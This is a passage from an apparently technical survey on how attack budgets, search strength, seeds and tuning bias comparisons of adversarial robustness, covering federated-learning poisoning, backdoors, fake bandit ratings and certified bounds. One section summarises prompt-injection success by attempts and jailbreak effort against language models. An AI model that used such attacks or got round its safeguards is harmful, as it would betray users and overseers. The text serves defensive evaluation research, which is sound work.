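| $p=\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

AutoAttack thus keeps a slight advantage in the setting where researchers use it most. The comparison at 12,000 queries is also unequal, since AutoAttack needed at most about 7,000 queries per image on these classifiers. The result for $p=2$ doesn't depend on the larger allowance, because the ensemble was already at least as good with 4,000 queries at the usual $\varepsilon$ on all 13 classifiers. However, one AutoAttack run gives only one point on the curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of $\varepsilon$ and joined the points with straight lines.

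AutoAttack's query counts also show that an equal limit does not mean equal use. With $p=\infty$, it used 192 queries per image on one classifier and 6,691 on another, because it stops working on an image once it finds a mistake. The classifier that received fewer queries gained no advantage, since further queries could not have made a wrong answer worse.

### Ranking whole curves

To rank classifiers, Scionis and colleagues compare each curve with a *defence frontier*, the curve of an imaginary classifier that is as robust on each image as the best classifier in the pool. Its $d(x)$ for each image is the largest that any of them achieves. The *Defense Optimality Index* is the area under a classifier's curve divided by the area under this frontier.

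The area under a robustness curve is the average of the smallest changes, so we can calculate the index for the two classifiers above. The frontier has changes of 3, 3, 6, 9 and 12, which add up to 33. Classifier A's add up to 19 and B's to 30, so A scores 19/33, or 0.58, and B scores 30/33, or 0.91.

The index that Scionis and colleagues present as a way to rank defences without selecting an $\varepsilon$ still involves a choice, because averaging over all values of $\varepsilon$ gives large budgets the same weight as small ones. B ranks above A in the example because two of its images withstand very large changes, but an operator who expects only small changes should prefer A. Scionis and colleagues similarly advise users to consider where along the curve robustness matters for them.

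The ranking of real classifiers also changes with $\varepsilon$. With $p=2$ on CIFAR-10, one classifier kept 71.1 per cent accuracy at the usual $\varepsilon$ and another 58.9 per cent, but the second did better at larger budgets and scored slightly higher on the index, at 60.4 per cent against 59.5. As $\varepsilon$ varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places. With $p=\infty$ on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, all ten classifiers moved at least two places. For $p=\infty$, though, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of classifiers whose order reversed beyond the usual $\varepsilon$.

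The number of queries mattered much less. For six of the eight combinations of data set and norm, the index gave exactly the same ranking at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so this result holds for classifiers that such attacks can test properly. A defence that hides its gradient could still score too well.

### Ten steps or two hundred

A weaker search can give much less stable results. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept $\varepsilon$ fixed and varied the number of attack steps, which they call the budget. They tested 42 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. They attacked with PGD, the step-by-step method that part of AutoAttack builds on, and counted how many correctly classified images were still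 classified correctly after the attack.

For one encoder, ViT-B/16, the survival rate fell from 60.1 per cent after 10 steps to 8.4 per cent after 200. For another, DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2.0 points. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. The survival rate at 10 steps did not predict the later loss (rank correlation −0.006).

Huang and colleagues found a better clue in the same short test. Let $M$ be the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival. The gradient at the original image predicts that the worst permitted change will reduce this gap by some amount $L$. A single step actually reduces it by $D_1$, and an attack of $k$ steps by $D_k$. The *drift* is

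$$\frac{D_k - D_1}{L}$$

If $M=3$, $L=2$, $D_1=1.5$ and $D_{10}=2.5$, the drift is 0.5 and the image survives with a gap of 0.5. A large drift means the later steps did much more damage than the first, which suggests further steps may do more still. The median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. If a tester could run the long test on only 11 encoders, picking those with the largest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while picking those with the highest survival rates would find 5. Testing fewer encoders matters because the 200-step test took 41 hours of GPU time, compared with about 2 hours for the 10-step test.

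Increasing the number of steps from 200 to 500 changed little, and the rankings of losses at the two settings had a correlation of 0.996. Four encoders trained to resist attacks lost nothing when the number of steps rose from 10 to 200, though only at the small $\varepsilon$ that Huang and colleagues used.

The short test attacked every encoder for the same 10 steps, so it met a simple standard of equal resources, but its results were still misleading. An attacker with access to the model has no reason to stop after 10 steps. The case for realistic limits is much stronger when the limit comes from the attacker's circumstances.

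### Poisoning in deployed federated learning

In federated learning on phones, an attacker is limited by the number of phones it can control. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the usual experiments with the conditions of deployed systems. Earlier papers on attacks that lower overall accuracy had assumed 50 to 100 participants, with 20 to 50 per cent of them compromised. A phone keyboard such as Google's has about a billion installations, so compromising 25 per cent would mean controlling 250 million phones.

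Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker realistic. One poisons the data on up to 0.1 per cent of devices but cannot interfere with the training software. The other breaks into the software and can send any update. This is harder, so they limit this attacker to 0.01 per cent of devices, which is still 100,000 out of a billion phones. At their estimate of \$25 per device, those phones alone would cost \$2.5 million, while 250 million phones, a quarter of the billion, would cost more than \$6 billion.

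The experiment uses a realistic number of attackers but doesn't weaken the attack in other ways. The attacker still tunes the attack's magnitude to each aggregation rule.

With the plain mean on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.6 per cent without an attack, 85.1 per cent with poisoned data and 82.9 per cent with poisoned updates. On the data set of customers' purchases, the corresponding figures were 85.4, 85.3 and 76.4 per cent. For a third data set, of handwritten characters, the paper reports the loss from poisoned updates inconsistently, as 10 points in its introduction and about 2 in its results section. With the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum or *norm-bounding*, which shortens any update longer than a set limit before averaging, accuracy fell by at most about one point on any of the three data sets.

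At these levels, the accuracy a rule loses when nobody attacks can matter more than the attack. In a CIFAR-10 setting where the clients' data differed, Krum reached only 46.9 per cent accuracy without an attacker, while the mean, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding all reached 86.6 per cent. An operator who chose Krum would permanently lose almost 40 points of accuracy to prevent a loss of 3.7 points.

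The accuracy reported for the mean, however, probably belongs to a model from before the first attack, because Shejwalkar and colleagues, like ByzFL, report the accuracy of the best checkpoint. The server picks only a few dozen clients per round. With 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent of all clients compromised, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Against the mean, that attacker multiplies its update by a huge number, such as $10^{20}$, and a single such update stops all further learning.

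The robust rules do not depend on such luck. When Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their strongest attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients compromised, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm-bounding lost less than 5 points. Norm-bounding takes little more computation than the mean, so the researchers question whether deployed systems need anything more elaborate.

### Attackers who can only change labels

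A realistic limit may also restrict what corrupted workers can do. In *label poisoning*, a worker follows the training procedure, but some of its data are mislabelled. For example, users who mark spam as legitimate mail can poison a spam filter without touching its software. Peng, Li and Ling (2024), in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that the plain mean can be the best rule against such an attacker.

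Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned workers, $\bar g$ the honest average and $\bar p$ the average of the poisoned gradients. The mean's output is $(1-\delta)\bar g + \delta\bar p$, so its error is

$$\delta\,\lVert \bar p - \bar g \rVert \le \delta D$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average. For a robust rule, the analysis guarantees an error of at most $c\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is the greatest distance between an honest gradient and the honest average. The constant $c$ depends on the rule and cannot be less than $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when up to a third of the workers are poisoned.

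With one poisoned worker in ten, the guarantee is $0.1D$ for the mean and at best $0.125\,\xi$ for a robust rule. The mean's guarantee is better if $D$ is less than $1.25\,\xi$, which requires the honest workers' data to differ so much that their gradients lie about as far from the average as the poisoned ones do. Peng and colleagues prove that $D$ and $\xi$ become comparable in softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, when the workers' data are different enough. They also show that the mean's final error then grows with $\delta$ and $\xi$ at the slowest rate possible for any of the rules they consider.

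Their experiments had ten workers, one of them poisoned. When the data were spread evenly, almost all the rules did about as well as training without an attack. When each worker held a single class of images, every rule lost accuracy but the mean lost least, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that a worker with the only images of some digit sends a gradient unlike the others, so a rule that removes outliers removes what the model needs to learn that digit. In runs with intermediate splits, the mean also did best when the split was fairly uneven, unless the poisoned worker flipped every label.

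The result depends on keeping $D$ small. If workers can send unrestricted Byzantine values, neither $D$ nor the mean's error has a limit. Even an attacker who only changes labels can gain influence by adding data. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that compromised clients produced longer updates when trained on more mislabelled examples, and recommend capping the size of each client's data set.

### Fake ratings

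Realistic limits don't always make a learner look safer. Earlier attacks on bandits, learners that see the reward only for the option they choose, often let the attacker change that reward by any amount in every round. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, point out that nobody running a fake-review campaign can do this. Their attacker cannot alter genuine feedback and can only add a limited number of fake records, with rewards inside the permitted range, such as one to five stars.

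The range rules out large changes, but the attacker can compensate by adding more records. Suppose a restaurant has 100 genuine ratings that average 4 stars and the attacker wants to lower the average to 2.5. If ratings could take any value, one fake rating of −147.5 would be enough. With a minimum of one star, the attacker needs 100 fake ratings.

Timing helps keep the number of fake ratings down. Zeng and colleagues attacked a standard learner, UCB, which favours options that have done well or that it has seldom tried. The attacker waits until UCB has tried an option often enough, then adds enough bad ratings to make it look worse than the option the attacker wants to promote. UCB then rarely returns to the option with the bad ratings, so they stay effective for a long time.

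In a test with ratings of ten films over a million rounds, the attacker promoted the least popular film, and UCB chose it 99.68 per cent of the time. The result was the same when the attacker could add at most ten fake ratings at a time for any film. When the same fake ratings were added at random times, UCB chose the film only 0.02 per cent of the time. UCB had no filter for fake ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well a protected system would do.

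### Attempts and hours

Developers and testers of language models have started to report resources this way. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives prompt injection success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

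The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures jailbreaks by the hours of work they take. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models, though the institute eventually broke every system it tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

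An operator learns more from these figures than from being told that every model can be broken. But an hour of expert work is a less stable unit than a query. A more skilled team would need fewer hours, and anyone can reuse a jailbreak once somebody has shared it.

### Budgets that turn out too low

Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that people often underestimate an attacker's budget, and there is some evidence for this. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute reported joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A defence that takes a person seven hours to break may take much less time once the attack is automated.

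The reply is convincing for limits on effort. An attacker can easily make another attempt or run another hundred steps, and the results above changed greatly between 1 and 200 attempts and between 10 and 200 steps. A result at a low level of effort is therefore weak evidence of how a defence would perform against a slightly more patient attacker.

It is weaker for limits on corrupted devices, which can be checked directly because Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested shares far above their own estimates in the federated learning study. With 1 per cent of clients compromised, which is 10 times their estimate for poisoned data and 100 times their estimate for poisoned updates, the robust rules still lost less than one point in most settings. At 10 per cent they were no longer highly robust. The advice to use norm-bounding therefore holds even if their estimates are much too low, but advice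 to use the plain mean would not, because poisoned updates did it serious harm at 1 per cent.

Even the advice on norm-bounding assumes that attackers cannot register fake devices in large numbers. If they can, the price of phones no longer limits how many devices they control. The attacker in PoisonedFL, for example, added one fake device for every five genuine ones.

Relying on limits on what an attacker can do is riskier still, because the protection can disappear all at once. An operator may choose the plain mean because workers can only corrupt their labels. If a single worker finds a way to send an arbitrary vector, it can ruin the model. A robustness curve over the share of poisoned workers would not show this risk, since every point on it assumes that the workers only change labels. Having the server cap the length of the vectors it accepts reduces the risk, because the cap keeps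 $D$ bounded whatever the workers do.

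## Whether the search is equally hard on every learner

An experiment can rank two learners in the wrong order even when the attack is tuned to each of them. Suppose the strongest attacks tried lower learner A's accuracy to 60 per cent and learner B's to 55, but stronger attacks that nobody tried would lower A to 40 per cent and B to 50. The experiment would then rank A as more robust, although B is.

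The lowest accuracy that a search finds is only an upper bound on the true worst case, and two upper bounds say nothing certain about which true value is larger. Write $M(L)$ for the lowest accuracy found for learner $L$, $R(L)$ for the true worst case, as before, and $g(L)$ for the gap between them, which is never negative. Then

$$M(A) - M(B) = \bigl(R(A) - R(B)\bigr) + \bigl(g(A) - g(B)\bigr)$$

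In the example the gaps are 20 and 5, so a true difference of −10 appears as +5. The comparison ranks the learners correctly if the two gaps differ by less than the true values do, even if the search misses the worst attack on both learners.

Tuning can therefore make a comparison worse. Suppose an attack of fixed magnitude leaves A at 60 per cent and B at 70, which is the correct order. The experimenter then tunes the attack and finds a magnitude that lowers B to 55, but none that lowers A further. The order is now wrong, even though both figures are at least as close to the truth as before.

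Nobody can measure how far a search falls short of the true worst case without knowing that worst case, so the evidence that a search is equally hard on every learner has to be indirect. Most of it comes from running a second search and seeing which learners' results change.

### Where a second search finds more

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, say they want their search to be equally effective against every training method. They test networks on artificial scenes. A program generates each scene from between 13 and 69 numbers that control features such as layout, lighting and pose, and the attacker looks for the scene on which a network makes its largest error. Because they measure error instead of accuracy, their result is a lower bound rather than an upper bound, and the true worst error may be larger than the one they find.

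They prove that some of their search methods would come arbitrarily close to the worst scene if they ran forever, but that after any number of queries there can still be a network whose large failure has yet to turn up. A search that has stopped improving may therefore have found the worst scene, or it may just be stuck.

One of the training methods in the paper's comparison draws scenes at random. Another, the paper's own Simple-PAT, keeps looking during training for scenes on which the network does badly. In one task, the network marks the pixels that belong to a chair. The table gives the largest error each search found, averaged over five networks per training method. CMA-ES and the genetic algorithm generate new scenes from the most damaging ones found so far, while TuRBO fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next scenes.

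| Search | Random scenes | Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 4.52 | 0.07 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.70 | 0.62 |
| TuRBO | 4.44 | 1.71 |
| All six searches | 4.71 | 1.77 |
| All six, plus scenes found against other networks | 4.78 | 2.16 |

In the full evaluation, Simple-PAT reduces the worst error by a factor of about 2.2, but a tester using only CMA-ES would have reported a factor of more than 60. Simple-PAT uses a small version of CMA-ES in training, so it has probably removed the failures that CMA-ES finds easily and left others in place. On the networks trained with random scenes, the three searches give results within 6 per cent of each other, so a tester who compared them only on those networks would have concluded that the choice of search hardly matters.

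The last row comes from an additional test that needs little computation, in which each network is also tested on the worst scenes that the searches found for the other 24 networks. This raised the error by about 1 per cent for random scenes and by 22 per cent for Simple-PAT. Simple-PAT still had the lower error, but the original searches had underestimated its error by more.

In another chair task, with 69 numbers per scene, relying on a single search could reverse the ranking of the two methods. TuRBO alone found an error of 0.41 for random scenes and 0.51 for Simple-PAT, whereas the full evaluation found 2.50 and 0.87.

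A search can also fail because of how the task is set up. In an early version of the first chair task, any change to an object's position or size also changed its colour, seemingly at random. The searches on Simple-PAT's own networks found an average worst error of 1.13, but scenes taken from searches on other networks raised it to 3.11. The erratic colours had kept the search from finding failures that were still there, much as some defences hide the gradient from an attacker.

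### Attackers trained on one learner and tried on another

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) reports a similar exchange with corrupted rewards. The learners play a bandit game with five options for 500 steps. In 40 per cent of the steps, the attacker can add a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each option's reward. The five amounts form a vector, and the attacker incurs a penalty if the vector's length exceeds a budget of 3.

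One learner, DPT, is a small transformer trained on many such games. It learns a new game from its own choices and rewards, without changing its parameters. AT-DPT is the same model after further training alongside attackers. Thompson sampling chooses each option with a probability equal to that option's estimated chance of being the best. crUCB, a version of UCB that uses a trimmed mean, and the robust version of Thompson sampling include protection against corrupted rewards.

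Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each learner and then tested every attacker on every learner. The figures show regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, so higher means more harm. Each column shows one attacker, named after the learner it trained against.

| Learner under attack | AT-DPT | DPT | Thompson | Robust Thompson | UCB | crUCB | Random amounts | No attack |
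|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.8 | 29.8 | 28.3 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 63.6 | 59.4 | 62.0 | 59.1 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson | 106.3 | 97.7 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson | 102.9 | 97.0 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 104.1 | 95.8 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 91.2 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| crUCB | 86.0 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

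A tuned comparison would use only the diagonal, where each learner faces its own attacker, but none of the six learners did worst there. The attacker trained against AT-DPT did the most harm to the other five, and random amounts did the most harm to AT-DPT. Those random amounts stay within the budget and have the same form as the trained attacks, so AT-DPT's own attacker could have produced them but did not. This may be partly because that attacker had trained against a different copy of the model.

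AT-DPT comes first, DPT second and crUCB third whether we use the diagonal or the largest figure in each row, so the main result holds. But using the largest figures reduces AT-DPT's lead over DPT from 35 to 25. UCB and the robust version of Thompson sampling also change places, though the margins of error for these two overlap.

The search failed more clearly when the attacker's budget rose from 3 to 5. UCB's regret under its own attacker fell from 88.1 to 50.5, while crUCB's barely moved, from 82.5 to 80.0. An attacker with a budget of 5 can do everything that a budget of 3 allows, so UCB's true worst case cannot have improved. The search did worse at the larger budget, and much more so for UCB than for crUCB. Taken literally, the figures imply that crUCB is more robust than UCB at a budget of 3 but less robust at a budget of 5.

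An attacker can also turn out weak because its victim performed badly to begin with. The original version of crUCB was flawed because it could score an option so low after one try that it hardly ever tried it again. With 10 per cent of the rewards open to attack, its regret was 79.3 without an attack and 81.3 under the attacker trained on it. That attacker produced a regret of only 22.4 when used on Thompson sampling, compared with 28.4 for the attacker trained on Thompson sampling. The attackers learn by trial and error which changes reduce the victim's reward, and a victim that does badly whatever happens probably gives them little to learn from. If we judged robustness by the rise in regret, the flawed crUCB would look much more robust than Thompson sampling, with a rise of 2.0 compared with 19.5.

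Sasnauskas and colleagues then gave the attacker a memory of earlier steps, so that it could respond to what the learner had done. The regret of AT-DPT trained only against attackers without memory rose from 22.8 to 88.1. Thompson sampling's regret, measured each time under its own attacker, rose from 94.3 to 104.2. If the threat model allows a memory, the simpler search had understated AT-DPT's regret by 65 points and Thompson sampling's by 10. Training against attackers with a memory reduced AT-DPT's regret to 37.1.

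### Choosing the worst of several noisy results

An incomplete search makes learners look more robust than they are. Random variation between runs can make them look less robust than they are. Both effects are larger for some learners than for others.

If ten attack magnitudes all lower a learner's true accuracy to 70 per cent, the measured averages will scatter around 70, and an experimenter who reports the lowest will tend to understate the learner's accuracy. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the ten will be on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value, where the standard error is the typical error of one average.

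Reporting a learner's lowest average accuracy across magnitudes understates its true worst case, and the penalty is larger for noisier learners. Suppose two learners both have a true accuracy of 70 per cent at every magnitude, but single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points for the first and 10 for the second. If the experimenter averages five runs per magnitude, the standard errors are 0.9 and 4.5 points, and the reported worst cases will average 68.6 and 63.1 per cent. The second learner appears 5.5 points less robust only because its runs are noisier. The penalty also grows with the number of magnitudes tried, from 0.85 standard errors with three to 2.04 with thirty.

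Running the chosen magnitude again with new random seeds removes this bias, because the new runs played no part in the choice. Let $a_\tau$ be the true accuracy at magnitude $\tau$, $\hat a_\tau$ the measured one, and $\hat\tau$ the magnitude with the lowest measurement. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_\tau \hat a_\tau\Bigr] \;\le\; \min_\tau a_\tau \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[a_{\hat\tau}\bigr]$$

The left side is the average result an experimenter reports when reusing the search runs, and the right side is the average result of the fresh runs. In the example, the fresh runs average 70 per cent for both learners. When the magnitudes really differ in effect, noise will sometimes make the experimenter pick one that is not quite the worst. The fresh result is then too favourable to the learner, as it is after any incomplete search.

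A search inside each training round mostly avoids this bias, since it chooses the magnitude by a distance rather than by final accuracy. The bias returns when the experimenter takes the minimum over several attacks, as in *Fixing by Mixing*. In that paper's results on MNIST with very uneven data, the standard deviation between seeds ranges from 0.6 points for Krum, which some attacks always reduce to chance accuracy, to 21.4 for the trimmed mean. The paper uses the same five seeds throughout, which helps a little because a seed that gives low accuracy under every attack cannot make one attack look worse than another.

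### What five seeds can miss

Nugent and Deng show how much a claim about the worst case can depend on the number of seeds. In one of their tasks, a network estimates which way a curved surface faces at each pixel. They trained five networks with Simple-PAT and five on random scenes, then searched for each network's worst scene. The worst errors averaged 27 degrees for Simple-PAT and 43 for random scenes. Four of the Simple-PAT networks had worst errors between 19 and 28 degrees, but the fifth reached 44.

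That one network made the result inconclusive. Nugent and Deng use the Mann–Whitney test, which depends only on the ranks of the results. Ten results can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible $p$-value, when the groups separate perfectly, is 2/252, or 0.0079. With the bad network in the sample, the $p$-value was 0.056 against random scenes and 0.15 against two other methods.

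They repeated the comparison with fifteen seeds. Simple-PAT again averaged 27 degrees, with almost the same standard deviation, but the $p$-value was now at most 0.002 against every rival. They estimate from a simulation that, if a rival's errors were 1.5 times as large, the test would detect the difference 33 per cent of the time with five seeds, 69 per cent with ten and 84 per cent with fifteen.

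In the larger sample, two of the fifteen Simple-PAT networks also had a worst error above 40 degrees, about as bad as networks trained on random scenes. If two in fifteen is the true rate, an experiment with five seeds will miss such networks almost half the time and make Simple-PAT look more reliable than it is. An operator usually deploys one network, so the average of 27 degrees may matter less than the chance of getting a bad one.

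On the scenes where these two networks failed, the other Simple-PAT networks had an average error of only 15.7 degrees, so the failures were specific to each bad network. An experimenter who searched for the worst scene on one network and reused it on the other fourteen would therefore miss most of the harm. A fair test requires a new search for each trained model.

### Tuning the defence

Learners, like the attacker, have settings to tune, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step. A comparison can go wrong if someone tunes these more carefully for one learner than for another, or at the wrong moment.

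An operator has to choose the settings, as well as the aggregation rule, before the attack. Writing $L_h$ for the learner with settings $h$, the best that the operator can guarantee is the left side of

$$\max_h \min_{a} \mathrm{acc}(L_h, a) \;\le\; \min_{a} \max_h \mathrm{acc}(L_h, a)$$

The right side is the result when the experimenter picks the best settings separately for each attack, which can make the learner look more robust than it would be in use.

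Research on attacks often has the opposite fault, with hardly any attention given to the defence's settings. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, surveyed 15 papers on *backdoor* attacks, which teach a model to give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image. In these papers, the malicious workers made from 1 to 15 passes through their data per round, while the honest workers nearly always made 2.

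In the experiment that introduced the attack A3FL, the honest workers' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held the rate constant, the backdoor's success after the attack ended was about 42 per cent lower, though the model's ordinary accuracy was also lower, by up to 9.7 per cent.

They then looked for better settings, trying 24 combinations against four attacks, with and without four defences. The attacker could see the server's announced settings and adjust its own in response. With the combination they recommend and no other defence, an attack called Chameleon succeeded on 12.3 per cent of inputs containing the trigger, compared with 72.3 per cent under the original settings. Ordinary accuracy fell from 88.9 to 84.7 per cent.

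Their results contain another case of unequal search. To save computing time, they chose the settings against an attacker who optimises one setting at a time, and afterwards they added an attacker who searches all the settings together. The stronger search raised Chameleon's success rate by less than 2 points. It raised A3FL's success rate against the defence FoolsGold from 52.5 to 72.8 per cent, still below the original 95.0.

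A more basic worry is that Lachnit and Karame chose the settings by their results on four attacks and then reported the benefit on the same four. This selection favours the defender. In separate experiments with a fifth attack, they found that the individual settings had similar effects, so the benefit is less likely to be confined to the original four. Testing the recommended combination on attacks that were not used to choose it would give better evidence.

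Tuning can also change how effective a defence appears. With the recommended settings, backdoors had about the same average success with a defence as without one. In an experiment at conventional settings, a defence may therefore appear to provide protection that the operator could have had by adjusting the learning rate.

The rivals of a new method need the same care. When Sasnauskas and colleagues first ran the robust version of Thompson sampling, they followed its inventors' advice for an unknown amount of corruption. Its regret without any attack was 49.3, compared with 8.9 for plain Thompson sampling. Tuning one parameter to their own test reduced the robust version's regret to 10.5. Such tuning gives a rival an advantage it would not have in use, so AT-DPT's lead over the tuned version is more convincing than a lead over the untuned one would have been.

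People who compare optimisers, the procedures that update a model's parameters at each step of training, have argued about tuning for years. An optimiser with one setting is easy to tune in ten trials, while one with four settings may need hundreds. Giving both the same number of trials favours the simple optimiser, but allowing unlimited trials favours the flexible one and hides how much tuning it needs from users who can run only a few. Tuning an attack raises a similar choice, but a badly tuned attack makes the learner facing it look better than it is, whereas a badly tuned optimiser looks worse than it is.

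A check like the one on the attacker's budget above also works for comparisons of optimisers. Gradient descent with momentum includes plain gradient descent as the special case in which the momentum is zero. If momentum does worse in a benchmark, the cause is therefore either noise or poor tuning. But tuning time matters more for optimisers than for attacks, because tuning is part of the work of using an optimiser.

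### Bounds from the other side

A certificate bounds the worst case from below, so together with an attack it confines the true value to an interval. If $C(L)$ is the accuracy that a proof guarantees, then

$$C(L) \le R(L) \le M(L)$$

and B is certainly more robust than A if $C(B) > M(A)$. In the opening example, no certificate could show that B is better while the best known attack on A leaves it at 60 per cent, because B itself falls to 55. But if someone found an attack that lowered A to 45, a certificate of 46 for B would settle the matter, even though neither search had reached the worst case.

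For aggregation rules, *Fixing by Mixing* offers a guarantee called $(f,\kappa)$-*robustness*. A rule $F$ has this property if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ of them with average $\bar x_S$,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar x_S \rVert^2$$

This resembles the resilience condition of Farhadkhani and colleagues, but it measures the honest workers' disagreement by the variance of their vectors rather than by the largest distance between two of them. It holds whatever the Byzantine workers send, so it requires no search for an attack.

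No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose $n-f$ workers send 0 and $f$ workers send 1. If the honest workers are the ones who sent 0, their variance is zero, so the rule must output 0. But the honest workers could instead be the $f$ who sent 1 and $n-2f$ of those who sent 0. Their average is then $f/(n-f)$ and their variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. The squared error of the output 0 is $f^2/(n-f)^2$, and dividing it by the variance gives $f/(n-2f)$.

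The table gives the values of $\kappa$ that the paper proves for four rules. It also gives their numerical values when 4 of 17 workers are Byzantine, and each rule's lowest accuracy over the five attacks in the MNIST experiment with very uneven data. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

| Rule | Proved $\kappa$ | $n=17$, $f=4$ | Lowest accuracy (%) |
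|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 3.9 | 27.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 8.3 | 57.9 |
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| Limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.44 | |

The two medians have the same guarantee, but their lowest accuracies are 38 points apart. The trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee but does much worse than the geometric median. These results are consistent with the theory, because a proved $\kappa$ is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest value that works. That smallest value is between 0.44 and 3.9 for the trimmed mean, and another example in the paper shows that it is at least 0.86 for the medians and Krum. These ranges overlap, so the theory does not determine which rule has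 the smallest true $\kappa$.

The paper's own improvement shows the same looseness. *Nearest neighbour mixing* replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, itself included, before the server applies the rule. The new guarantee is

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

For the trimmed mean with 17 workers, the formula gives 11.9, which is three times as bad as the guarantee without mixing. But in the experiment, mixing raised the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy from 27.5 to 79.0 per cent. The formula is still useful because it makes $\kappa'$ small when the Byzantine share $f/n$ is small. Without mixing, the guarantees for Krum and the two medians are not small even then.

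Even an exact $\kappa$ would not give a ranking by accuracy. It implies that, after many rounds of training, the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient is at most about $4\kappa G^2$, where $G^2$ limits how much their gradients differ. A short gradient means that training has nearly converged, which can also happen at a poor model. The certified image classifier in Croce and Hein's tests was a much easier case because its guarantee, like the test result, was an accuracy.

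Guarantees of this kind cover one round at a time. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify a whole course of learning against an attacker who watches it and adapts. Their learner updates its parameters $\theta$ after every data point. With probability $\varepsilon$ the next point comes from the attacker, who may choose any $z$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{A}$ and knows everything that has happened so far. If $\ell(\theta)$ is the harm at parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$ stands for the parameters after the next update, then for any function $\lambda$ the attacker's long-run average harm is at most

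$$\sup_{\theta,\; z\in\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda(\theta')\bigr] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)$$

We can think of $\lambda$ as harm the attacker has stored in the parameters for later. The expression adds the harm done now to the expected change in stored harm. Over a long run these changes average to zero, so the average harm cannot exceed the largest value this sum can take in a single step.

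One example is a learner that keeps a running average, updating by $\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$. The attacker wants to make the estimate as high as possible, so $\ell(\theta)=\theta$. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, every term in $\theta$ cancels and only the expected value of the next data point remains. If honest points average 2, one point in ten comes from the attacker and no point may exceed 5, the certified bound is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 5 = 2.3$. An attacker who always sends 5 reaches this bound, so it is tight and no other strategy can do better.

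Few problems have bounds that are easy to compute. Bose and colleagues derive computable bounds for mean estimation and for two-class linear classifiers. For a neural network, finding the largest value over all possible parameters would itself be a hard search, and if that search stopped too early, the result would no longer be a certificate.

The defender can also use a bound, where one is available, to tune the learner. Bose and colleagues choose the learner's settings by minimising the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certified harm, averaged over simulated data sets. This choice does not depend on any particular attack, so the settings cannot be fitted to the attacks a tester later runs.

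## How to calibrate attack strength when testing a defence

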